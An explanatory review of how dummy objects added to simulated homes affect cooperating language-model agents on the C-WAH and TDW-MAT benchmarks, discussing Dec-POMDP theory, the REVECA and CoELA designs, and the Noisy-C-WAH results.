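# Dummy objects as a robustness test for cooperating agents in household and transport tasks

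## Cooperative household and transport tasks, and what a dummy object adds

An embodied agent is a program that acts on its surroundings through a real or simulated body. To study cooperation, researchers often give two such agents a shared chore in a simulated home, such as finding certain objects and carrying them to a certain place before time runs out. Many of these agents now use large language models to plan and communicate. Real homes also contain many things unrelated to the chore, so some researchers add dummy objects, which agents can see and handle but no goal requires. If a team slows down when dummy objects are added, its score in the original home overstates how well it copes with clutter.

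*REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical goal, in which two agents, Alice and Bob, must put one pudding, one juice, one apple and two cupcakes on a coffee table. The home has a living room, a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom. An agent in the kitchen sees everything in the open there, but it can't see into the other rooms, or into the fridge or cabinets until it opens them. This restriction is called partial observability. Each agent can hold two objects, so the five items take at least three deliveries. The agents can message each other, but sending a message takes a time step that the sender could have used to walk or open a cabinet.

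Suppose Alice sees a cupcake in the kitchen and moves on to search the living room. Bob then comes into the kitchen and takes it. Alice's memory still places the cupcake there, so if she plans to go back for it, her plan is invalid. Seo and colleagues call this a false plan. In their example, Bob has written that he found the apple in the kitchen, which is Alice's one clue that he may well have picked up the cupcake too.

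### The formal model

The standard model for this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It goes back to a conference paper of 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. For $m$ agents it has these parts:

- A finite set $S$ of states, with a start state $s_0$. In a household task, a state fixes where every object and agent is and which containers are open.
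- A set of actions for each agent, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$. The next state depends on what all the agents do.
- A set $\Omega^i$ of observations for each agent $i$, and a table of probabilities $O(o^1, \ldots, o^m \mid a^1, \ldots, a^m, s')$ for what each agent perceives after a joint action has led to $s'$.
- One reward $R(s, a^1, \ldots, a^m)$ for the whole team, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps the team has.

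A local policy $\delta^i$ maps the observations that agent $i$ has received so far, $o^i_1, \ldots, o^i_t$, to its next action. A joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that this is hard because the outcome depends on all the agents, while each must act on local observations alone.

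Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon planning problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time when two or more agents have only partial views of the state. A computer can solve the problem in polynomial time for a single agent that sees the full state. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the multi-agent version, and an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Household agents therefore rely on search heuristics, or on a language model's judgement about what to do next, instead of computing optimal policies.

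The household version adds messages between agents. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, split each agent's actions into world actions and a communication action, $A_i = A_i^W \cup A_i^C$, and its observations into what it senses and what its teammates send, $O_i = O_i^W \times O_i^C$. They write the shared goal as a set of sub-goals, $G = \{g_1, \ldots, g_k\}$, and assign a cost to every action, including communication. Bernstein and colleagues had already explained the reason for such a cost using the example of two robots that push a box together and have less time to push if they spend time talking. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026) also have each message reach the partner one step after the sender writes it.

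### Two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built two test environments for this problem by adding communication to older challenges. Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) runs on VirtualHome-Social, a household simulator, and ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) runs on ThreeDWorld, a general-purpose simulator.

| | C-WAH | TDW-MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10 episodes | 24 episodes |
| Goal | 3 to 5 sub-goals | 10 target objects to one destination |
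| Time limit | 250 steps | 3,000 frames |
| Carrying | Two objects at a time | Two at a time; a container takes up to three more objects |
| Messages | At most 500 characters | At most 500 characters per frame |
| Main metric | Average steps to finish | Transport rate |

The C-WAH episodes cover five chores, with two episodes each: preparing afternoon tea, washing dishes, preparing a meal, putting away groceries and setting a dinner table. A goal is a list of conditions with counts. For example, ON(plate, dinnertable): 2 means that two plates must end up on the dinner table. A team fails the episode if it has not met every condition by step 250.

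In TDW-MAT, the agents carry either food (apples, burgers, bread) or "stuff" (pens, purses, calculators) to a bed. The simulator places objects where people would expect to find them, with food mostly in kitchens and stuff often in offices. Each scene also has two to five containers, such as tea trays or baskets. Fetching a basket takes time and is worthwhile only when several targets lie near each other, and the agents lose the basket once they deliver it. A single action, such as moving forward half a metre or turning 15 degrees, takes several frames, so the 3,000 frames allow far fewer than 3,000 decisions.

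Researchers still used both TDW-MAT and C-WAH in 2026, though not for every purpose. *LLawCo* (2026), which fine-tunes its agents, reports results on TDW-MAT and an extension of PARTNR, another household benchmark. It leaves out C-WAH because C-WAH has no training split.

### Scores, and what the agents see

On C-WAH, the main score is the average number of simulation steps a team needs to finish a task, so lower is better. In *REVECA*, Seo and colleagues also measure travel distance, the average number of metres the agents cover. A needless walk raises both measures, while a needless message adds a step but no distance. On TDW-MAT, the score is the transport rate, the share of target objects delivered before time runs out.

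Zhang and colleagues also report an efficiency improvement, $\Delta M / M_0$, where $\Delta M$ is the difference between two scores and $M_0$ is the larger of the two. A conventional search-based planner working alone on C-WAH needed 111 steps, and two of their language-model agents working together needed 57. The improvement is $(111 - 57)/111$, or 49%.

Those 57 steps come from the symbolic setting, in which the simulator gives each agent a list of the objects in its current room, with their names, locations and states. In the visual setting, each agent gets a colour image and a depth image from its own viewpoint, with a 60-degree field of view, and the same team needed 92 steps. C-WAH's visual setting also supplies an image that marks each object's identity, so the team probably spent most of the extra steps looking around and few because of mistaken recognition.

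In TDW-MAT, researchers can measure how much object recognition affects performance. Zhang and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, an image-segmentation network, to pick out objects in the camera images, then repeated the runs with oracle perception, in which the simulator supplies the correct labels. The transport rate of their GPT-4 agents rose from 0.71 to 0.85. *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose agents discuss a long-term plan before they act, reports a larger gap with the weaker GPT-3.5, from 57% without oracle perception to 84% with it. Any study of clutter has to state which setting it used, because only an agent that must recognize objects in camera images, rather than read them from a symbolic list, can mistake a dummy object for a target.

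These averages also vary for reasons unrelated to clutter. Zhang and colleagues ran their language-model agents only once per episode because of the cost. In *REVECA*, Seo and colleagues ran the same agent design on C-WAH with GPT-4o mini and measured 65.5 steps. They ran it again for the 2026 paper, with the same version of the model, and measured 60.4. On TDW-MAT, the two transport rates were 53% and 62.5%. A difference of five steps between a clean and a cluttered home would therefore be weak evidence by itself.

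### CoELA, the baseline agent

The agents in those repeated runs use the CoELA (Cooperative Embodied Language Agent) design, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023 together with the benchmarks. Researchers usually compare later systems with it. A CoELA agent runs five modules in order each time it has to decide what to do.

The perception module turns raw input into a description of the scene. On TDW-MAT it outlines the objects in the camera image, uses the depth image to place them in three dimensions, and flattens the result into a floor map of 12.5-centimetre cells.

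The memory module has three stores. Semantic memory holds the map, task progress, the agent's own state and its partner's last known state. Episodic memory holds the most recent actions and messages. Procedural memory holds the code for skills such as grasping, and the models' parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that semantic memory can be wrong because the partner may have moved something without the agent seeing it, and these errors cause false plans.

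The communication module drafts a message before the agent decides whether to talk. Its prompt to the language model contains the instructions, the goal, a text description of the current state, the recent actions and the dialogue so far. Zhang and colleagues start the dialogue with two sample messages, in which Alice and Bob promise to report the goal objects they find and the sub-goals they finish. They also include a closing note instructing the model to keep messages accurate, helpful and brief.

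The planning module then lists every high-level action currently available, including "send this message", and the language model reasons step by step and picks one. The execution module finds the shortest path and converts the chosen action into primitive movements. When Zhang and colleagues removed the execution module and let the language model control each movement directly, the agents struggled to finish any task.

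In one published prompt, Alice is in the kitchen, and the goal is to put a wine, a pancake, a poundcake, a juice and an apple on the kitchen table. Her list has 14 options: send the drafted message, explore the living room, explore the bedroom, check one of ten unopened containers, or grab the apple she can see. GPT-4 chose to check a kitchen cabinet. The goal needed only one apple and Bob was already holding one, so the team no longer needed the apple in front of Alice. Even in a home with no dummy objects added, the planner has some irrelevant options, and these change as the work proceeds.

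### Dummy objects and other kinds of noise

The spare apple is not a dummy object, because it is of a kind the goal requires and Bob could have used it if he had not found his first. Seo and colleagues define the dummy objects in *REVECA* as "interactive but unrelated to the task objectives". Their example is a fork that Alice finds in the kitchen while the goal is to bring wine, cupcakes and a pudding to the coffee table. The same fork would be a target in the dishwashing chore. Whether something is a dummy object depends on the goal, so a researcher has to check each added object against each episode's goal.

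In the formal model, a dummy object enlarges the state and the observations, and it may add actions, since an agent can pick it up. It does not change the sub-goals $G$ or the reward for meeting them. If the object blocks no path and hides no target, a joint policy that succeeded before still succeeds when the agents ignore the object. The best achievable score is therefore unchanged, and a team that does worse has lost time because of how it handles information.

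Robotics papers also use "noise" for several other problems, and a result about dummy objects does not carry over to them. Sensor noise is a false report about a real object, as when the segmentation network on TDW-MAT labels a purse as a basket. A report of a dummy object can be correct and still be useless. Noise can also damage messages between agents. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming noise-free broadcast, so Bob receives exactly what Alice wrote, even if forks are added to the kitchen. *MECoBench* (2026), a cooperation benchmark for agents that process images as well as text, tests teams under noisy and incomplete prior information. This noise affects what the agents know beforehand and does not require extra objects in the home.

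Moving obstacles, such as a person or a pet, change which routes are open from one moment to the next, whereas a dummy object stays where it is until an agent moves it. *REVECA* uses the phrase "dummy obstacles" once, but it describes them as things to interact with and does not mention blocked routes. Hostile objects differ from dummy objects because an adversary chooses them to mislead. Zhang and colleagues remark that their agents tend to trust their partners and go along with them, which could make them less efficient if a partner were malicious. Dummy objects cannot test for that weakness, since nobody has picked them to exploit the agent.

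The researcher runs the episodes once in the clean condition and once in the noisy condition, which adds dummy objects, and compares steps, distance or transport rate. The goals, agents, language model and step limit stay the same. Noisy-C-WAH adds 10 or 20 dummy objects per episode. The home in the clean condition already contains stoves, cabinets and surplus apples, so the difference between the two scores measures only the effect of the added objects.

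## How an added object can disturb observation, planning and messages

Added objects can slow a team down in a cluttered home for two reasons. They may make the chore longer, so that even a perfect team would need more steps, or the agents may handle them badly even though the chore is no longer than before. The average number of steps doesn't distinguish these cases, so a researcher needs to know when the best joint plan still works after the objects are added.

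### When the best joint plan stays the same

Suppose a researcher adds $d$ dummy objects to a home. Let $s$ be the state of everything that was already there and $x$ the positions of the dummies, so that the new state is $(s, x)$. The best plan for the original home works as well as before if three conditions hold:

- While nobody touches a dummy, the rest of the home behaves as it did: $P'(s' \mid s, x, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)$ for a joint action $a$. This fails if a dummy blocks a path, or fills a container or surface that the agents need.
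- Each agent still perceives everything it perceived before and can tell which entries in its observation are dummies. This fails if a dummy hides a target.
- The reward still depends only on $s$ and the actions.

The best achievable score in the cluttered home is at least as high as in the original one, because each agent could delete the dummies from its observations and then apply the best joint policy for the original home. The agents would choose the same actions, the original part of the state would change as before, and the team would collect the same reward.

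Adding dummy objects could in principle raise the best score the agents can achieve. If the researcher tends to put dummy forks near the target plates, a fork is a clue to where the plates are. Placing the dummies independently of the targets removes this clue. An agent could also use a dummy as a signal. For example, Alice might leave a fork in a doorway to show Bob that she has searched the room. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) calls this indirect communication, because one agent's action changes what the other observes. The signal gives no advantage in C-WAH, because Alice could replace each touch of the fork with a message that takes one step and reaches Bob in any room. If the dummies are placed independently of the targets, the best possible score in C-WAH therefore stays exactly the same.

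Most of the related theory concerns a single planner, and some of it doesn't fully apply to a dummy object such as a fork. *Dynamic probabilistic logic models for effective abstractions in RL* (2021) uses an older definition, in which a variable is irrelevant if it never influences the reward or any relevant variable. A fork doesn't quite meet this definition, because an agent has two hands and can carry only one cupcake while holding a fork. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with exogenous variables, such as the weather, which change regardless of what the agent does. It proves that a policy that is optimal without these variables is also optimal for the full problem. A fork is not exogenous in this sense, because an agent can pick it up.

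*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) makes a finer distinction by calling a fact "causally linked" if it keeps its original value throughout every optimal plan and changing it could increase the plan's cost. When every action has a cost, "nobody is holding the fork" is such a fact. If the fork starts out of the way, it is harmless until someone picks it up.

Dummy objects can make planning take much longer even when they don't change the best plan. If each of 20 dummies could be in any of 30 places, the number of states would grow by a factor of $30^{20}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$. In a Minecraft task, Kumar and colleagues cut a planner's time from over 57 minutes to just over 3.5 minutes by removing what the task didn't need.

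With two agents, clutter can also change Alice's best reply to an imperfect Bob while the best joint plan stays the same. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) proves that an agent can leave out part of a problem without loss if it keeps track of how that part influences its own part. Bob's behaviour is one such influence on Alice. If Bob wastes trips on forks, Alice may do best to take over some of his errands, even though she would never mistake a fork for a cupcake.

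### When the added objects make the task harder

A box in a narrow hallway lengthens every trip through the hallway. Forks that cover the coffee table force the agents to clear a space, which takes at least two actions per fork. Even a perfect team would need these extra steps, so the researcher can't count them as errors by the agents.

*Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with blocks. A robot must stack block B on block D, but block A sits on top of B. A planner that considers only B and D produces no valid plan. Adding A fixes this, and the planner can still ignore block C. The paper calls a set of objects sufficient if planning with only those objects gives a plan that works in the full problem.

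A researcher can check whether a benchmark's added objects interfere with a chore by taking a plan that finishes it in the clean home and replaying that plan in the noisy one. If the plan no longer works, or needs more steps, at least one added object has got in the way.

The replay can't catch every problem, because it skips the search for hidden targets. Suppose a cupcake is equally likely to be in any of 10 closed cabinets. An agent that opens them one by one finds it after opening 5.5 cabinets on average. With two extra empty cabinets that look like the rest, the average rises to 6.5. The old plan still works on replay, because the extra cabinets don't block or hide anything. But the agent can't delete them from its observations, because it can't tell which ones they are. It can delete an added fork if the simulator supplies the fork's name and the goal is to find cupcakes.

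### A fork's path through an agent

Suppose the goal is to bring wine, two cupcakes and a pudding to the coffee table, and Alice finds a fork in the kitchen. The fork is not in her way, so any time she loses on it is due to her own error.

A dummy object such as a fork first appears as an entry in the agent's observation list. In REVECA, the entry for an apple gives its number, name, position, room and state, and the available action, which is to go and grab it. A fork would have the same fields, and none of them marks it as a dummy object, so the agent has to work that out from the goal.

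The effect of a dummy object also depends on how the agent's memory is designed. On TDW-MAT, CoELA's map has classes for targets, containers, destinations and agents, and Zhang and colleagues offer the planner grasp options only for targets and containers. A dummy object would appear on that map as an occupied patch of floor unless the vision network mislabelled it. The effect on C-WAH is less clear. Seo and colleagues describe CoELA as storing everything it acquires as text, but the prompt that Zhang and colleagues published for Alice names only the apple, the table and the unopened containers in her kitchen, and a simulated kitchen probably holds more than that. Some objects may therefore be filtered out before the language model receives anything, and a dummy object such as a fork can disturb the planner only if it passes that filter.

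A dummy object that gets through can add an option to the agent's list of actions. Alice's published prompt had 14 options. With 20 dummies and one grab option for each, the list would reach 34 once she had seen them all. The description of the home would also get longer, and Seo and colleagues expect language models to reason worse over longer input.

The fork can also end up in a message. REVECA agents start each episode by exchanging their positions and what they see around them. A fixed template produces "I found" followed by an object and a room, and the language model only rewords this to sound friendlier. In the published example, Alice receives a message about a bathroom cabinet. The template would also accept a fork, and Alice would then extract its name and number from the message and store them.

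The most wasteful mistake is picking up the wrong object. If Alice walks to the fork and picks it up, she has one hand left. With both hands free, she can deliver the wine, the cupcakes and the pudding in two trips. If the fork takes up one hand on one of those trips, she needs three trips.

### The whole memory or a fixed number of entries

A planning prompt can include the agent's whole memory or a fixed number of retrieved entries, $K$. If the memory holds $n$ entries about the original home, adding $d$ dummies increases the whole-memory prompt to $n + d$ entries, while the retrieval prompt stays at $K$. REVECA uses $K = 3$. It ranks entries by a relevance label that the language model assigned earlier and breaks ties by how near the object is.

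A fixed $K$ keeps the prompt short but makes the agent depend on the ranking. If the filter wrongly gives three nearby forks the top label, the forks fill all three places, and a cupcake further away is left out of Alice's options. An agent that uses its whole memory would still have the cupcake in its prompt, though among many other things.

Even a dummy correctly labelled as irrelevant can appear among an agent's options when the agent has found little else. In one published REVECA prompt, an agent looking for forks to put in the dishwasher can explore the living room, the kitchen or the bathroom. The first two have medium relevance and the bathroom has none. The prompt includes a warning that an option without relevance distracts from the goal, and the model chose the living room.

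Filters can also discard an object the task needs. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) points out that removing even one critical object can make a task unsolvable. In a home, a filter might discard the fridge that contains the wine. Silver and colleagues guard against this by lowering their threshold and planning again until a plan works, including every object if necessary. REVECA's ranking gives some of the same protection, since a low label moves the fridge down the list without deleting it.

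Filtering also takes computing time. Seo and colleagues measured 5.32 seconds for relevance estimation with GPT-4o mini, using a prompt that covers one object at a time. If that figure is for one object, labelling 20 dummies in sequence would take about 106 seconds. The count of simulation steps does not include this time.

### A worked example of filter errors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a filter wrongly marks a dummy as relevant with probability $p = 0.02$, independently for each dummy. The chance of at least one error among $d$ dummies is

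$$1 - (1 - p)^d,$$

which is about 18% for 10 dummies and 33% for 20. A filter that is right 98% of the time would therefore make a mistake in one of every three homes with 20 dummies.

If every error leads to a wrong grab that wastes eight steps, the expected loss is $d \times p \times 8$, or 1.6 steps with 10 dummies and 3.2 with 20. The eight steps are three to walk to the object, one to pick it up, one to put it down and three to walk back. Both losses are smaller than the five-step gap between the two runs of CoELA on C-WAH with the same model. A loss of this size could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark of ten episodes.

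The calculation assumes that an error on one dummy makes an error on the next no more likely. Similar objects break this assumption. Silver and colleagues point out that a model that scores objects one by one can only give the same score to all copies of an object, such as three eggs in a recipe. If it is wrong about one fork, it is wrong about all of them. Keeping the 2% rate for each kind of object, 20 dummies give these results:

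| Dummies | Chance of at least one error | Typical wrong labels when it happens | Average wrong labels per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different kinds | 33% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 kinds, 5 copies each | 8% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 1 kind, 20 copies | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |

The average is the same in each row, but with 20 copies errors are rare and come all at once. At eight steps each, 20 wrong grabs would use 160 of the 250 steps in a C-WAH episode. A researcher who ran ten episodes, each with 20 copies of a different object, would have an 82% chance of seeing no errors.

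A language model that samples its answers can label two identical forks differently, so it may mislabel some copies of an object and not others. Each copy still has the same chance of being mislabeled, and that chance depends on the goal. A fork is more likely to be mislabeled when the goal is to put plates on the dinner table than when it is to put groceries in the fridge. The filter can have an average error rate of 2% and still mislabel a few objects most of the time.

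### What a partner changes

A second agent doubles the opportunities for error if both agents see every dummy. With 40 independent labels per agent, the chance of at least one error rises from 33% to 55%. But if Alice and Bob use the same model, they will probably misjudge the same objects, and both may set off for the same fork. Dividing the rooms between them reduces the risk because each agent has fewer dummies to label, although messages about dummies undo part of that benefit.

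REVECA has a check against duplicated trips, but it doesn't test whether the goal needs the object. Before Alice acts, the language model estimates whether Bob has already taken the object. The prompt gives Alice's relevance label and adds that Bob "would think so too". If Alice has wrongly given the fork a strong label, the model's estimate treats the fork as relevant to Bob as well. She may then use a step to ask him, and he may use one to reply. If he hasn't taken the fork, the check approves her plan and she goes to fetch it.

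A true report about an irrelevant object can still cause problems. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) provides a formal model for weighing the cost of communication against team performance. In those terms, reporting a harmless fork has a cost and no benefit. CoELA keeps only a fixed number of recent messages, so the report may also displace a useful older one about a cupcake. And since these agents tend to trust their partners, Bob may treat the fork as important because Alice mentioned it.

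Bob could also correct Alice. If she announces that she is going to fetch the fork, he can reply that nobody needs it. This works best when he uses a different model or has a clearer view of the goal, since an identical agent may repeat her mistake. But Alice doesn't know which of her plans are wrong, so she would have to announce them all. In the invented example with 20 dummies, she makes four necessary grabs and 0.4 wrong ones on average, so the announcements would take 4.4 steps. They would save only 3.2 steps even if Bob caught every error. Correction is therefore worthwhile only if the messages are also useful for something else, such as dividing up the rooms.

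A researcher could test these predictions by running the same agent alone and in a pair, with and without dummies. Adding dummies should make the pair waste a larger share of its steps than the lone agent if partners mostly amplify each other's errors, and a smaller share if they mostly correct them. The researcher could then trace the difference through logs of wrong grabs and messages.

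## Noisy-C-WAH, the controlled experiment with dummy objects

Noisy-C-WAH keeps the chores of C-WAH and adds dummy objects to the homes. Seo, Lee and colleagues introduced it in May 2024, in *LLM-Based Cooperative Agents Using Information Relevance and Plan Validation*, to test their own agent design, REVECA (relevance- and validation-enhanced cooperative language agent). They used GPT-3.5 in the first version of the paper and added GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. Both versions compare REVECA with CoELA.

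### What the experiment adds to a home

Each noisy episode adds 10 or 20 dummy objects to the original. A C-WAH goal asks for three to five objects, so an episode with 20 dummies has four to seven of them for every target. The chores, the 250-step limit and the available actions stay the same. The simulator supplies the object names, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can recognize objects in an image.

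Seo and colleagues give the number of dummy objects, but not their kinds or the rule for placing them. C-WAH's goals use ten kinds of object: cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice, wine, pancakes, poundcakes, coffeepots, plates and forks. A fork is a target in only some of the chores, so the dummies must either change from chore to chore or come from outside these ten kinds. This choice affects how hard the test is, because a language model will rarely put a towel on a tea table but might fetch a pancake when the goal requires a poundcake.

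Where the dummy objects are placed affects how many of them the agents see. An agent that walks into the kitchen sees every fork on the counter at once, but it sees forks in closed cabinets only when it opens the doors, and a team that finds its targets early may never see most of them. An episode with 20 dummy objects could therefore contain 20 distractions or only a few. Forks on the coffee table could even lengthen the chore for a team that makes no mistakes. Another research group can't rebuild the same test from the paper alone, and a reader can't rule out that some of the extra steps were unavoidable.

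### How REVECA picks its next action

Suppose the goal is to put one pudding, one juice, one apple and two cupcakes on the coffee table, and Alice sees a cupcake in the kitchen. A prompt gives the language model the goal, the object and the room, and the model picks one of four relevance labels:

- Strong: the object is a target or otherwise part of the goal.
- Medium: the object helps with the goal but isn't critical.
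- Low: the object has a minimal effect on the goal.
- None: the agents don't need the object.

The cupcake is a target, so its label is strong. For a similar goal with wine, cupcakes and a pudding, the model gave the fridge a medium label, because the fridge might contain a target but isn't one. The label stays with the object in Alice's memory, so the model doesn't have to reassess the whole home each time she plans.

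When Alice needs a new action, a sorting algorithm ranks the entries in her memory. Entry $i$ comes before entry $j$ if

$$R_i > R_j \quad \text{or} \quad (R_i = R_j \text{ and } P_i > P_j).$$

Here $R$ is the relevance label and $P$ is the relative proximity, which is higher when Alice is closer to the object than Bob is. Alice often can't see Bob, so his position may be a guess. For example, if his last message mentioned the kitchen, her memory places him at the centre of the kitchen. Only the top three entries in the ranking go into the planning prompt.

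In the example that Seo and colleagues print, the agent is now in the bathroom with empty hands and believes that Bob is in the living room. The prompt offers three options:

| Option | Relevance | Relative proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the cupcake | Strong | Closer than Bob |
| Check a kitchen cabinet | Medium | Closer than Bob |
| Check a bedroom cabinet | Medium | Farther than Bob |

The prompt describes proximity in words because Seo and colleagues found that the model performed much better with such phrases than with numerical distances. It also uses chain-of-thought prompting, telling the model to think step by step before it answers. The cupcake is the obvious choice here because it is a target and Bob is farther away.

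Bob may already have taken the cupcake, so the language model checks the plan before Alice acts. It predicts where Bob has been from the messages he has sent since she last saw the cupcake. In the earlier example, the model infers from his message about the apple that he has been in the kitchen, so Alice has to ask him whether he took the cupcake. If he did, she drops the plan, deletes the information it was based on and plans again in the next step. If he didn't, she goes to fetch it. When the model predicts that Bob was never near the object, she goes without asking, which saves the time a question would take.

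REVECA agents send messages only at the start of an episode, when they finish a sub-goal, and when they ask or answer these questions. A conventional pathfinding algorithm then plans the walk, and ready-made code carries out the grab.

This procedure usually handles a fork well. In another example, the goal is to fetch wine, cupcakes and a pudding, and the model labels a fork "low" because somebody might eat the cupcakes or pudding with it. "None" fits the prompt's definitions better, since nobody needs a fork to move food to a table. The mistake is harmless as long as Alice's memory holds a cupcake labeled "strong" and two cabinets labeled "medium", because those three entries fill the prompt and leave no room for the fork.

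Dummies could do damage later in the episode, when Alice has used up her better options. In one of the published prompts, exploring the living room also has a low label. A nearby fork with the same label would tie with the living room, and would rank above it if the fork was closer to Alice, relative to Bob, than the living room was. Three such forks would keep the living room off Alice's list, even if the last cupcake was there. This is more likely with 20 dummies than with 10. The labels don't capture that the room might contain a target, while the fork can't.

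### Results in the original homes

On the original C-WAH chores, a REVECA team on GPT-4o mini needed 44.2 steps on average, and a CoELA team on the same model needed 65.5. With GPT-3.5, the averages were 48.9 and 71.9, so REVECA took about a third fewer steps with either model. Seo and colleagues also list 57.0 steps for CoELA on GPT-4, a figure they took from the original CoELA paper. REVECA needed 56.0 steps on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A one-step difference between separate sets of runs is too small to rank the two, but the similar results suggest that a better agent design can make up for a weaker model.

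The size of REVECA's lead is less certain. In the 2026 rerun by Seo and colleagues, REVECA needed 46.8 steps on GPT-4o mini, and its lead over CoELA shrank from 21.3 steps to 13.6.

### Results with 10 and 20 dummy objects

Seo and colleagues plot the comparison with CoELA in the cluttered homes in a line chart, without printing the values. They report that REVECA did better than CoELA on both steps and distance, whichever model it used. Tables also give REVECA's results with 20 dummies, for GPT-4o mini in the AAAI paper and for GPT-3.5 in the first version. With 10 dummies, the results for both designs appear only in the chart.

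| Team | Steps, clean | Steps, 20 dummies | Distance, clean | Distance, 20 dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVECA, GPT-4o mini | 44.2 | 53.4 | 38.4 m | 46.0 m |
| REVECA, GPT-3.5 | 48.9 | 63.6 | 40.3 m | 54.4 m |
| REVECA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | Chart only | 47.1 m | Chart only |
| CoELA, GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | Chart only | 53.6 m | Chart only |
| CoELA, GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | Chart only | 61.3 m | Chart only |
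| CoELA, GPT-4 | 57.0 | Not run | Not reported | Not run |
| Search-based planner | 69.4 | Not run | 59.0 m | Not run |

Adding twenty dummies increased the REVECA team's step count by 9.2 (21%) with GPT-4o mini and by 14.7 (30%) with GPT-3.5. REVECA therefore handles clutter better than its rival, but clutter still slows it down. The smaller increase with GPT-4o mini would fit the idea that dummies affect better models less, although two models and ten episodes are weak evidence for a trend. The 9.2-step increase is at least larger than the 2.6-step difference between REVECA's two results without dummies on the same model.

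In the clean homes, each agent on GPT-4o mini covered about 0.87 metres per step. With dummies, the extra 9.2 steps came with an extra 7.5 metres, or 0.82 metres per step. The distance would have grown much less if the team had spent the extra time mostly on messages. The agents seem to have walked further, perhaps because they went to fetch dummies, or because dummies pushed better options out of the prompt and they searched rooms in a worse order. One wrong grab per episode would account for most of the loss if it took eight steps, as assumed in the earlier worked example. Seo and colleagues don't report how often agents picked up dummies, so the cause can't be determined from their averages.

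CoELA was already slower than REVECA in the clean homes, so its slower times in the cluttered homes don't prove that clutter hurts it more. That depends on what share of its speed each team lost. With 20 dummy objects, CoELA would have lost a larger share than REVECA only if it needed more than 79 steps on GPT-4o mini or more than 93 on GPT-3.5.

The chart's vertical axis gives some indirect evidence on this. It goes up to at least 125 steps, so if Seo and colleagues fitted it to their data, the slowest team probably needed more than 100, which is above both thresholds. That team must have been using CoELA, because REVECA was faster with every model. Clutter therefore probably hurt CoELA more than REVECA on at least one of the two models, but the axis doesn't show by how much or whether this holds for both.

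Seo and colleagues blame CoELA's decline on its growing text memory, which they argue hurts weak models most. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because REVECA and CoELA differ in more than memory. REVECA also tells the model which agent is closer to an object, checks for false plans and restricts when agents talk. Any of these could help in a cluttered home. Removing one part of REVECA at a time is a better way to find out which parts matter, and Seo and colleagues did this too.

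### What Seo and colleagues did not run

Seo and colleagues never ran CoELA on GPT-4 with dummy objects. In the first version of the paper, they explain that GPT-4 cost too much for extensive experiments. This matters because CoELA depends heavily on its model. Without dummy objects, its average fell from 71.9 steps on GPT-3.5 to 57.0 on GPT-4. The noisy comparison therefore used only the two models on which CoELA does worst. All the models in the experiment also date from 2024 or earlier. A current model might label a fork correctly more often, which would help REVECA, or cope better with a long, unsorted memory, which would help CoELA. The 2024 results don't show which design would gain more.

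There are also no results for the search-based planner in the cluttered homes. It doesn't use a language model, so long prompts can't confuse it. If the dummy objects had slowed it down too, that would suggest they made the chore itself harder, or at least harder to search. If it had still taken 69.4 steps, the other teams' losses would look more like a weakness of language models.

TDW-MAT had no noisy version either. On the original version, REVECA delivered 87% of the target objects running on GPT-4o mini and CoELA delivered 53%. Dummy objects could have a different effect there, because an agent has to turn in small steps to see a whole room and may see the dummies one by one instead of all at once. Seo and colleagues also tested REVECA in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which both players see everything, again without dummies.

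### The 2026 successor, PCE

Noisy-C-WAH seems to have had little use since the REVECA paper. Its creators had an obvious chance to use it again in 2026, when Seo and colleagues introduced a new design called PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator) and compared it with REVECA and CoELA. They used only the original C-WAH and TDW-MAT. These are the average steps on C-WAH:

| Language model | PCE | REVECA | CoELA |
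|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 77.2 |

PCE deals with the agent's uncertainty, such as whether there is food in the living room. The planner proposes an action and writes out its reasoning. The composer then picks out the assumptions in that reasoning and arranges them in a decision tree. Each branch stands for an assumption being true or false, and each path contains up to three assumptions and ends in an action. For example, the path "the living room has no food, but Bob knows where the cupcake is" might end with a message to Bob.

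The evaluator then scores every path with the formula

$$U(S, a) = L(S) \cdot G(a) - \lambda C(a).$$

$L(S)$ is the likelihood that the assumptions in scenario $S$ are true, and $G(a)$ is how much action $a$ would advance the goal if they are. The language model estimates both. $C(a)$ is a penalty that depends on walking distance or message length, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

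PCE has no separate relevance label for each object. Seo and colleagues write that the planner "inherently filters out irrelevant details", but they didn't test this with dummy objects. If the model correctly estimates that fetching a fork achieves nothing, the gain is zero and the cost term makes the score negative, so the formula should reject the fork.

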